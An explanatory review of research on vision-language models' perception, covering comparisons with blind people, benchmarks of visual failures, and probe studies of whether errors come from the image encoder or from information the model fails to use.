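Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest of the three traits to describe. If they learned mainly from descriptions, they should have agreed about it most. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. Colour can't be inferred this way, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

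The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and about 30% of blind participants thought elephants did, while 50% thought hippos did. Nearly all the sighted participants chose skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot and most blind people picked the giraffe. Inference sometimes gave a better answer than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said sharks had scales, compared with 20% of sighted ones.

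People make similar inferences about manufactured objects. Hauptman and colleagues, also from Bedny's laboratory, asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Blind participants gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual, and explained that bright colours grab a child's attention. On average, their estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. A 2021 study from the same laboratory found that blind and sighted people agree that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Blind participants could also reason this way about objects that were new to them, according to Emma Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society.

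People seem to learn well from language what kinds of things there are and why they look as they do. They learn arbitrary details, such as the colour of a particular animal, less reliably. In one of the laboratory's studies, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

Language models have a different profile, because they can memorise far more text than anyone could hear or read. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives sensible colours even for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink). Smaller models can go wrong because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "green" for bananas, citing Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan's *Learning about color from language* (2025). GPT-4's estimates of how many colours an object has correlated on average at 0.50 with both blind and sighted people's.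 When the researchers compared objects of the same shape, such as the two books, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23).

Blind people are an imperfect guide to what text alone can teach, because they have touch, hearing and a body. They know what "round" means from handling round things. The philosopher John Locke argued that this is why a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that touch explains part of their results. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) also suggests that touch matters. It reports that blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects that one can pick up and use, but less often for animals and other things. Colour is a cleaner test of language because it cannot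 be touched or heard. Even then, the comparison with models is biased in both directions, because blind people have sensory experience to help them understand descriptions, while models have read vastly more descriptions.

### How reading prepares a model to see

A model can't learn what is in a particular picture from any of this knowledge. The knowledge may even cause errors, as it seems to have done when Qwen3-VL-8B said that a pig pictured with five legs had four. But learning from text could still make a model easier to train on images later. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong et al., 2025) examined this in more than 100 controlled experiments.

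The researchers trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then turned each into a vision-language model. They attached an image encoder, trained the connection on a million captioned images, and trained the system further on 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions, about 2 million of which included pictures. This visual stage was the same for each mixture, so differences in the scores on 16 visual benchmarks should reflect the text used to train the models. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text. The experiments covered only still images and did not include early fusion.

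Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped a great deal, and scores kept rising until it made up about 75% of the mixture. Text describing objects, their properties and their layout also mattered, but a small amount was enough. In a finer search, the best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on the benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture in that search, so fine adjustments made only a modest difference.

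Han and colleagues argue that models get two separate things from text, an ability to reason that carries over to pictures and a more diffuse readiness to perceive that comes from reading widely. More reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy tasks in much the same way with each of the three encoders they tried, but results on perception-heavy tasks varied with the encoder. Performance on perception-heavy tasks also fell the most when the researchers removed perception questions from the visual training. This suggests that training on text can improve a model's reasoning about a picture more than its ability to extract information from it.

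A model can sometimes guess the answer to a visual question from its wording, so a higher benchmark score doesn't always mean the model sees better. Han and colleagues used a "blind" version of visual training to show that models can "hack" visual tasks through language.

Their largest experiment also fits their account less well than the smaller ones. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language ability and the other with more code and mathematics. After visual training, the second scored 38.6% overall and the first 37.3%. If extra reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning, the reasoning-heavy categories should have gained most, but the second model gained 2.7 points on general perception, 2.1 on reading text and charts, 0.7 on knowledge questions, and 0.3 on a category that includes counting objects and judging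 their positions in space. It was also slightly better at language tasks, so it may just be a better model overall.

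## Which visual tasks do the best models still fail?

Researchers began documenting these failures systematically in 2024. One paper from that year, *Vision language models are blind*, tested models on very simple drawings. Its tasks included counting the rows and columns of a grid and the single-coloured paths between two stations on a subway map (Liu, *Seeing vs. Counting*, 2026). Another, *BLINK*, turned classic computer-vision problems into questions about pictures. People scored 95.7% on it, and the leading models did much worse (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *Baby Vision*, 2026).

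BabyVision, a test by Chen and colleagues, shows how models performed as of January 2026. They listed basic visual skills from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then wrote 388 questions of 22 types. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

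| Task in BabyVision | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through crossings | 100% | 83.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70.0% (Doubao 1.8) |
| Match objects joined by tangled lines | 89.5% | 31.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Find the identical figure | 80.0% | 26.5% (Doubao 1.8) |
| Count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

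Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so the individual figures are rough. Gemini's 83.3% for following lines was also exceptional, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 both scored zero. Even Gemini often followed the wrong line after a crossing. In one question, tangled lines led from three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins, and Gemini swapped two of the bins after changing lines at a crossing.

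Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version of the test to children from one school, with 20 children in each of four age groups. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the average six-year-old. That gap is only about four questions, so the comparison with adults on the full set is much better evidence.

People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, so Chen and colleagues had image generators mark the answer instead of describing it. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved any of the mazes. The generators were different models from those that described their answers, and they were tested on only a subset of the questions, but drawing clearly didn't make the puzzles easy.

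### Where models have caught up

By September 2026 the best models were much stronger. Rasheed and colleagues tested six of them on 55 benchmarks, including BabyVision, BLINK and the simple drawings from *Vision language models are blind*. They combined the results into scores for 34 capabilities, so BabyVision has no separate score, though the table covers many of the same skills. The selection below gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six on most capabilities.

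| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Specialist or earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | – |
| Mathematics with figures | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 | – |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 | – |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
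| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | – | 78.4 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | – | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a 3D scene (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | – | 0.61 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

Astra matched people at reading text and two-dimensional spatial reasoning, and beat them on charts and mathematics with figures. It scored 11 points below people at counting and 22 points below them at recognition. The human scores come from the individual benchmarks, so different people took each test under different conditions, and a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

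Some of Astra's largest shortfalls are against specialist software. Its error was 2.3 times that of the specialist software in reconstructing a scene and 1.4 times in estimating depth. These shortfalls are not perception-rooted gaps in the sense used here, because people do not find the tasks easy. Nobody can look at a photograph and write down the distance to every point in it. Pathology also takes training, so the human score for it presumably comes from trained people.

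The best models can now mostly follow lines. In November, Su and colleagues found that Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max solved 80%. Those questions may be easier than BabyVision's. Qwen3-VL-235B, an older model tested on both, solved 32% of them but scored only 5% and 7% on BabyVision's two main line-following tasks. HumanSightBench is also more lenient, since it counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. Even so, Astra's 84% is a large improvement over the older model's 32% on the same questions.

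The leading models also seem able to compare the lengths of lines. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) recreated pictures of ten kinds of visual illusion that an earlier study had tried on 256 people. A typical question was which of two red lines is longer. The Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT Sol models it tested could estimate how often people would be fooled, but they rarely made the same mistakes themselves. Open models did much worse. Of the 11 tested, only Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed a set of control images, and it was about as susceptible as people to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another.

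The best models now beat people on some spatial judgements. In the real-image test in *FlowBench*, participants see an image of a tabletop from a video of a robot at work, read a description of one object's movement in centimetres, and answer a question about the result, such as which object would then be closest to another. GPT-6 Astra answered 89.9% of questions correctly, compared with 88.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 77.2% for people. The models' advantage was largest on questions with a threshold, such as whether two objects would be within a certain number of centimetres of each other.

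People were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged but 68.5% when it changed the answer, and they often answered as if nothing had moved, so poor eyesight is probably not the main reason for their errors there. Two of the 12 participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. The comparison is also rough, because the participants answered 240 of the 1,083 questions, Astra answered half of them and Fable a fifth, and the questions were not the same.

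In simulated rooms, by contrast, people scored 64.2% and Astra scored 60.2%. The human score is based on only 120 answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 72%, and neither people nor Astra is clearly ahead.

### What the best models still get wrong

Counting had the lowest average score across the eight models among the 21 visual abilities into which Su and colleagues divided HumanSightBench's 2,876 questions. Astra solved 65.6% of all the questions but 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better at counting. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions on every try.

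Mirrors and windows make counting harder still, because the number of things in view differs from the number that exist. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs of such scenes. In one, five cats are visible but only four exist, because one appears both directly and in a mirror. For each kind of object, they asked an average of about seven questions, including how many are visible, how many exist, how many are reflections and how many appear both ways. Five people answered all the questions about a kind of object correctly 96.0% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, did so 13.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 3.4% of the time.

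Requiring seven correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that got each question right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 13% of the sets. But the models also struggled with the simplest question, how many of the objects are visible, including reflections. The correct answer averaged about 11. Astra was wrong by 3.0 on average, and people by 0.04. A few very crowded pictures may account for much of Astra's average error, since some answers were well over a hundred.

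Models read ordinary text almost perfectly but still misread unexpected text. HumanSightBench includes a comic with the nonsense word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. Astra and three other models each read it three times, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". Another picture hides a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes, and the models identified it as a cat, a tiger or a fox. In a third, a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and every model answered that it was looking at the viewer. Su and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

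The gap is wider when a question requires interpreting what is visible. Guo and colleagues wrote 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped running for a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra, again the best model, answered 53.6% correctly, and software tools for inspecting the pictures raised its score only modestly. It scored 6.6% without the pictures, so guessing explains very little of its performance. Questions about social situations were the hardest for most models, and videos were harder than photographs.

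Guo and colleagues had rejected questions that needed only sharp eyes. If a close-up of one part of the picture made the answer obvious, they dropped the question. The 53% of wrong answers that they nevertheless attributed to perception came from:

- mistaking an object, a person or someone's role (20%)
- getting the direction that something faces wrong (12%)
- misjudging size or whether something fits (12%)
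- taking two things that overlap in the picture to be aligned in depth (9%)

A further 21% of the errors came from missing a decisive visual cue. Guo and colleagues classify these errors as latent inference, but the cue was visible, so they are perception-rooted by the definition used here. Including them raises the perceptual share to about 74%. These shares come from labels the researchers assigned to finished answers, and no experiment tested whether a model would have succeeded with better visual information.

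How well models judge size depends heavily on the details of the task. In Guo and colleagues' test, misjudged size or fit caused 56% of the errors on questions about what someone could reach and 62% on questions about what an object could be used for. Yet Astra beat people at estimating in centimetres in *FlowBench*, probably in part because each of those questions gave the width of a visible landmark, which the model could use to calculate the answer. A driver looking at a parking space has no such figure. Results also vary widely between models. Astra at its highest setting solved 22% of the questions about reach, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was weaker overall, solved 59%.

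### Why similar tests give such different scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% for counting and 98.1% for reading text in Rasheed and colleagues' study, but 27.5% and 58.0% in HumanSightBench. HumanSightBench's questions must be much harder for models, because scores were lower even though it was the only one of the two tests that allowed three tries.

They are harder largely because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered reliably. If a model answers 95 of 100 everyday questions correctly and researchers discard 90 of those 95, the same model scores 50% on the ten that remain. A score on a filtered test therefore shows what kinds of mistake remain and allows comparison between models, but gives little indication of how often a user would encounter a mistake.

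Reading text and interpreting shapes and charts make up 70.9% of HumanSightBench, so the overall score of 65.6% mostly reflects those skills and obscures the weakness at counting. Rasheed and colleagues also filtered, though less directly, by favouring benchmarks on which models still had room to improve.

Two of the gaps didn't arise from discarding the questions that models could answer. Guo and colleagues selected their questions through three rounds of human review and kept 15% of those their annotators wrote. Lu and colleagues looked for photographs in which reflections or glass changed the apparent count. Both concentrated on particular kinds of task, so their results overstate how much trouble a model would have with an average photograph.

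Humanity's First Exam is closer to the opposite extreme. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that are simple, relatable and surprising when a leading model fails them. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, which suggests that they can now answer most questions this easy, including many about pictures.

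Kelly and colleagues were more interested in reliability, so they grouped the 544 questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model succeeded consistently across a family and across repeated tries. On this measure, the average for the five best models fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's model, scored highest at 92.4%, as Faisal reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

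Much of that fall is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get four in a row right about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The lower figure still matters for anyone who relies on a model to do the same thing many times. Weaker models are far less dependable. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the families, but the least reliable succeeded consistently in only 18.6%.

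Counting a question as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds has the opposite effect and makes a model look better, by an amount that depends on whether its errors repeat. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would solve 78% of questions at least once in three attempts. A model that always solves the same 40% of questions and fails the rest would score 40%. Su and colleagues report only this three-attempt score, so Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be well below 65.6% or close to it.

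Evidence from a different task suggests that many perceptual errors do repeat. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examined models that had to list or locate everything of a given kind in a picture. In the photographs used for object detection, 76% to 99% of misses recurred in every repeated call, depending on the model and the source of the pictures. When the task was to click on the right point, a second call to GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of its errors, while a different model matched the wrong point only 39% of the time.

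A model can give different totals while missing many of the same objects. Astra gave three different totals for the coloured rings, but it may have found much the same rings each time and added them up wrongly. Liu found something similar with diagrams, where most of the Gemini models read small drawings correctly and then miscounted.

High scores can also mislead if a model trained on the test or on very similar material. The real images in *FlowBench* come from public robot videos that the models may have seen. Astra's accuracy was about 30 points lower in the simulated rooms than on the real images, compared with a 13-point drop for people. *FlowBench* attributes the lower scores mostly to smaller movements and finer distances, which would make the simulated questions harder for everyone, but acknowledges that familiarity with the videos may explain some of the models' larger drop.

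The same risk grows for any test after its release. BabyVision's questions have been public since January, so a high score from a later model could partly reflect exposure to them. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest, deliberately or by accident. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the public web and wrote new questions about them, so a model may have been trained on a picture but not on the question about it.

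### How quickly the failures are going

The safest way to measure progress is to compare successive models on the same questions. HumanSightBench includes two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in January, and Rasheed and colleagues published results for Astra in late September, so Sol and Astra both appeared within about nine months.

| Ability in HumanSightBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
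|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Reading grids | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Perceiving mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Visual reasoning | 40.6% | 50.0% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

Astra improved on every ability in the table, but by very different amounts. Its scores for tracing lines and counting both roughly tripled, but it still failed about one in six line-tracing questions and almost three quarters of the counting questions. It improved least on visual reasoning, a group of questions within the visual tracking category.

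Some of the improvement may come from using a more capable class of model, not just from the passage of time. On Guo and colleagues' questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The next Sol model, GPT-6.1, scored 46.6%, closing much of the gap with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's models improved steadily on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. BabyVision still used Opus 4.5 in January, and Guo and colleagues published in October, so the score nearly doubled in less than ten months. At that pace, the gap of about 40 points between the best model and people could close within a couple of years, but the questions models still fail may well be harder than the ones they have already solved.

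Models abruptly got better at locating objects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 31.1 for detecting objects in Rasheed and colleagues' tests. The later GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8-Max scored 89.1 and 87.0, both above the specialist detector's 78.4. For locating the joints of a human body, Fable scored 19.6 and Astra 75.2. These models come from different companies, so the difference partly reflects what each company chose to train for.

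Counting scores showed no such jump in that study. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the older models, scored 78.5% and Astra 82.7%, compared with 94.0% for people. A model can still miscount the objects in a crowded picture even if it can draw a box around nearly every one.

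## Do models fail to see the detail, or fail to use what they see?

A model that describes a right-facing dog as facing left may have made the error for one of two reasons. The vision encoder may have produced almost the same vectors for both poses, so the language model couldn't distinguish them (encoder loss). Or the vectors may have recorded the pose, but the language model didn't use that information in its answer (unused information). Encoder loss calls for a different encoder or more visual tokens. A better encoder might not help at all with unused information, which calls for training the language model to use what it already receives.

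A model's answers alone don't show whether it failed to see a detail or failed to use it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions in which the right answer had changed. Many models gave the same answer to both. The encoder could have produced similar representations of the two pictures, or the model could have repeated the textbook answer, so researchers have had to examine the models' internal states to distinguish these explanations.

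### Pictures that an encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Tong, Liu and colleagues, makes the best-known case that image encoders lose detail. They searched for pairs of plainly different pictures that CLIP treats as nearly identical. To automate the search, they compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A pair qualified if the similarity between its two vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

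They then wrote simple questions about the differences in 150 of these pairs, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit only if they answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would score about 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two kinds, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The best encoder scored 39.3% overall, and the largest, with 5 billion parameters, scored 33.3%. Two vision-language models built on CLIP also tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But each correlation is based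 on only nine data points, and some kinds of question may be hard for any model.

A more serious objection is that CLIP sums up a whole picture in one vector to match it with a caption, and the search for confusing pairs compared these vectors. A vision-language model receives a vector for each patch or block of patches, which may preserve a difference that the single vector drops. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that traced some of CLIP's apparent weaknesses to its use of a single vector and to its weak text encoder.

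There is more direct evidence that models lose small details. Qwen3-VL-8B got much better at questions about small objects when Ding and colleagues allowed it more visual tokens, so a lot of that detail must have been disappearing before it reached the language model.

### Models that do worse than their own encoders

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) argue that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. They tested models on six tasks that depend on looking closely. In one, a model is shown a marked point in one picture and must choose the corresponding point from four in another. A vision encoder can do this task without language if we pick the option whose vector is most similar to the vector at the marked point.

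Vision-language models often scored no better than chance, although their encoders contained the information that the tasks required. Fu and colleagues checked whether the information degraded inside the language model, but probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with written answers on several kinds of task. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose projection layer converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model.

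| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after projection layer | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Recognise dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Recognise bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Count one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Say whether an object is left of, right of, above or below another | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

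A probe trained on the image encoder's output could tell dog breeds apart, but LLaVA, the full model, rarely named them correctly. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to train LLaVA to answer questions were about dog breeds, and they suspect that this explains its errors. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of every breed.

They reached the opposite conclusion about spatial position and blamed the encoder, because the probe was right only about half the time. But the model's written answers were right 63% of the time, and a 13-billion-parameter version reached 74%. A language model without the picture scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The model can only learn where the objects are through the encoder, so the encoder must have supplied more information than the probe detected. The probe worked on an average of the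 vectors from all the patches, and averaging removes much of the information about position, so the probe's low score is poor evidence that the encoder lost that information.

### How many errors come from unused information?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models make mistakes despite having the right information. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a crowded photograph.

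Their probe uses the model's own vocabulary. A language model chooses its next word by converting a vector into a ranking of all the words in that vocabulary. Veikherman and colleagues applied that conversion to the vectors for the patches showing the object, at every layer of the language model. If the object is a yellow car, "yellow" should rank above most other colours. A small classifier combined the rankings from all the layers to decide whether the vectors contained evidence for the correct answer. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object. Together, the two probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

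The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The reasoning is easiest to follow with 100 of LLaVA's errors:

1. The probe reports that the evidence is present in 84.4 of them, on average, and absent in 15.6.
2. Suppose the evidence is really missing in *m* errors, and the probe notices a share *d* of these. It then makes *d* × *m* correct reports of absence. It may make some mistaken ones as well, so *d* × *m* can be at most 15.6.
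3. Nobody can measure *d* directly. As a substitute, the researchers added visual noise to the object, while leaving it recognisable, and ran the probe again. Their published bound implies that it now reported absence in about 69% of the errors.
4. They assume that *d* is at least this large, because a noisy object still provides some evidence and a case of truly missing evidence provides none. So *m* is at most 15.6 / 0.69, or about 22.5, and at least 77.5 of the 100 errors involve unused information.

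In general,

$$\text{share unused} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{P(\text{probe reports absence in the original picture})}{P(\text{probe reports absence in the noisy picture})},$$

where both probabilities refer to pictures that the model got wrong. For Qwen, the probe reports absence in 30 of 100 errors, and in about 77 after the noise. At most 39 errors can then be encoder loss, which leaves at least 61.

The bound depends on the assumption in step 4, which could be wrong. The vectors for a banana may favour "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow, even if the encoder lost this banana's colour. The probe would then detect evidence that isn't there, and it might do so more often with a clear picture than with a noisy one. If it detected only 40% of the cases where evidence was missing, as many as 39 of LLaVA's 100 errors could be due to encoder loss.

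The probe's standard for evidence is also fairly low. The correct colour's score is the share of other colours it outranks, so the probe could report evidence for red in patches where orange ranks first. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct, because the researchers simplified the labels by grouping "off white" under grey and "octagonal" under triangular. A model that called an off-white wall white would be marked wrong.

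They then tested the diagnosis by increasing the language model's attention to the patches showing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others, while making just under 5% of correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates supports the distinction between the two kinds of failure. But about three quarters of the errors attributed to unused information remained, so directing the model to the right place was usually not enough. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also improved the accuracy of models from four families by highlighting relevant regions, without any training.

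### Why a name helps

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models leave visual information unused because they turn visual comparisons into comparisons of words. A model asked to find the same point on two bicycles can label the point "pedal" on one and look for a pedal on the other. This doesn't work for the joint between two tubes of the frame, which has no common name.

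They tested this with a matching task like Fu and colleagues', with four options. They divided points on real objects into those with familiar names and those without. They also compared common shapes, such as stars, with randomly generated squiggles, and celebrities' faces with artificial ones. For the probe, they picked the option whose vectors inside the language model were most similar to the target's. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, either answering immediately or reasoning step by step, whichever worked better.

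| What the model had to match | Written answer | Probe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Celebrities' faces | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Unfamiliar faces | 65.7% | 74.1% | 8.4 |

The squiggle results are the strongest evidence for the explanation. The model's vectors distinguished the squiggles well, but the model matched them correctly only 57.1% of the time. When it reasoned step by step, its score fell to 37.7%, because it described the squiggles inaccurately and then relied on its descriptions. Shahgir and colleagues also converted the vectors into words at each layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for a star produced "triangle" or "pointed" and then "star", while those for a squiggle produced the irrelevant word "legs".

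Faces fit the explanation less well. The difference between the probe and the written answer was almost the same for celebrities and strangers, but the probe did much worse on strangers. This suggests the encoder distinguishes unfamiliar faces less clearly, perhaps because web captions name celebrities, which trains the encoder to tell them apart. For Gemma 3 12B, the probe matched only 42.1% of unfamiliar faces, compared with 89.3% of squiggles. The same model may therefore lose detail about faces in its encoder but fail to use the detail it has about shapes.

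The researchers then taught two small models arbitrary names for the squiggles. The training used single pictures and never included matching shapes across two pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at matching rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and to 62.8% when they were random strings of characters. Gemma 3 4B improved from 30.5% to 50.5% with ordinary words and to 65.1% with random strings. Qwen's best score was higher than the probe's 74.2% before training, so the training must have either improved the vectors or given the model access to information that the probe had missed.

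The models did not need names if they practised the comparison itself. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs of pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles of similar complexity. Though it had not trained on mazes, it also matched more than 99% of small ones and 62.8% of the most complicated ones. Its accuracy rose by 16 points on faces and 10.7 points on real objects. Since the model had no names for the new shapes, it had probably learned to compare them visually. The original design could evidently make such comparisons, but its earlier training had not taught it to.

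A preference for familiar words might also explain why GPT-6 Astra and other leading models read "cirto" as "grito". Nobody outside the companies that make these models can check whether the models' vectors contained the correct letters.

### Recognising something without recalling the facts about it

Many questions about pictures, such as where the moth in a photo lives, require knowledge as well as sight. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) devised a series of checks to find where four open models went wrong on such questions. They first asked whether the picture showed the correct moth, and whether it showed each of three others. A model that answered all four questions correctly counted as recognising the moth. If it then got the original question wrong, they asked again with the moth's name in the question.

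In both sets of questions, the most common outcome was that a model recognised the subject but did not know the fact, even when the question named the subject. This happened on 37% to 38% of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and on 51% to 64% of those about plants and animals. These are gaps in knowledge, and neither a better encoder nor better use of its output would fix them. Models failed on between 6% and 26% of questions because they did not reliably recognise the subject.

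In another 13% to 21%, the model recognised the subject and knew the fact, but answered correctly only when the question named the subject. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, describes this as a two-step problem in which the model has to identify what the picture shows and then recall something about it. According to Vo and colleagues, research on the models' internal workings suggests that the first step finishes too late in the models' layers for the second to happen.

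This is a different kind of unused information from the squiggles, because a name exists and the model fails to use it. But the recognition check gave the model the name and asked for a yes or no, so some models may have passed it without being able to produce the name themselves.

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict which kind of failure would occur, then applied a matching remedy, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases the largest part of the gain came from GPT-5 supplying the missing facts, so the result gives little indication of how much accuracy would rise if models made better use of visual information.

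Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested whether models use what they have learned from pictures when reading text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in random order, and asked models to count each shape. The task is easy with the finished drawing, but with only the code, a model has to work out which lines belong together and what angles they form.

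The researchers compared vision-language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families with the text-only models underlying them. Both kinds did about equally badly with the code, although the vision-language models did well with the drawings. Probes also found no more information about the shapes in the vision-language models' processing of the code than in the text-only models'. Training on images had taught the vision-language models to use visual tokens when a picture was present, but had not changed how they handled a description of the same scene.

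Singh and colleagues tested whether models had already learned from text alone everything about shapes that they could apply to code. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read the code for a drawing and reproduce the internal states that the original model formed from the drawing itself. They gave the copy no counts and did not mention counting. It became better at counting shapes from code, even for scenes with more shapes than it had seen in training, though the gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The improvement shows that the models could have made more use of their visual training than they did, though this was a single artificial task.

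### When present information is still hard to use

These studies make a good case that open models often fail to use information they have. They don't rule out the encoder as a cause, because its output can contain information in a form that the language model cannot easily use. The original pixels contain every visible detail, but that doesn't mean the model has those details. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of details in the encoder's vectors.

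*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* gives an example of information that is present but hard to use. It identified directions in the models' internal states that correspond to visual concepts, such as colours, and found that models tended to make particular errors where these directions overlapped. A probe trained on one concept might still separate it from the others, even though the language model confuses them because it has to handle them all at once. In that case, a better encoder could reduce errors that, based on the probe's results, looked like failures to use available information.

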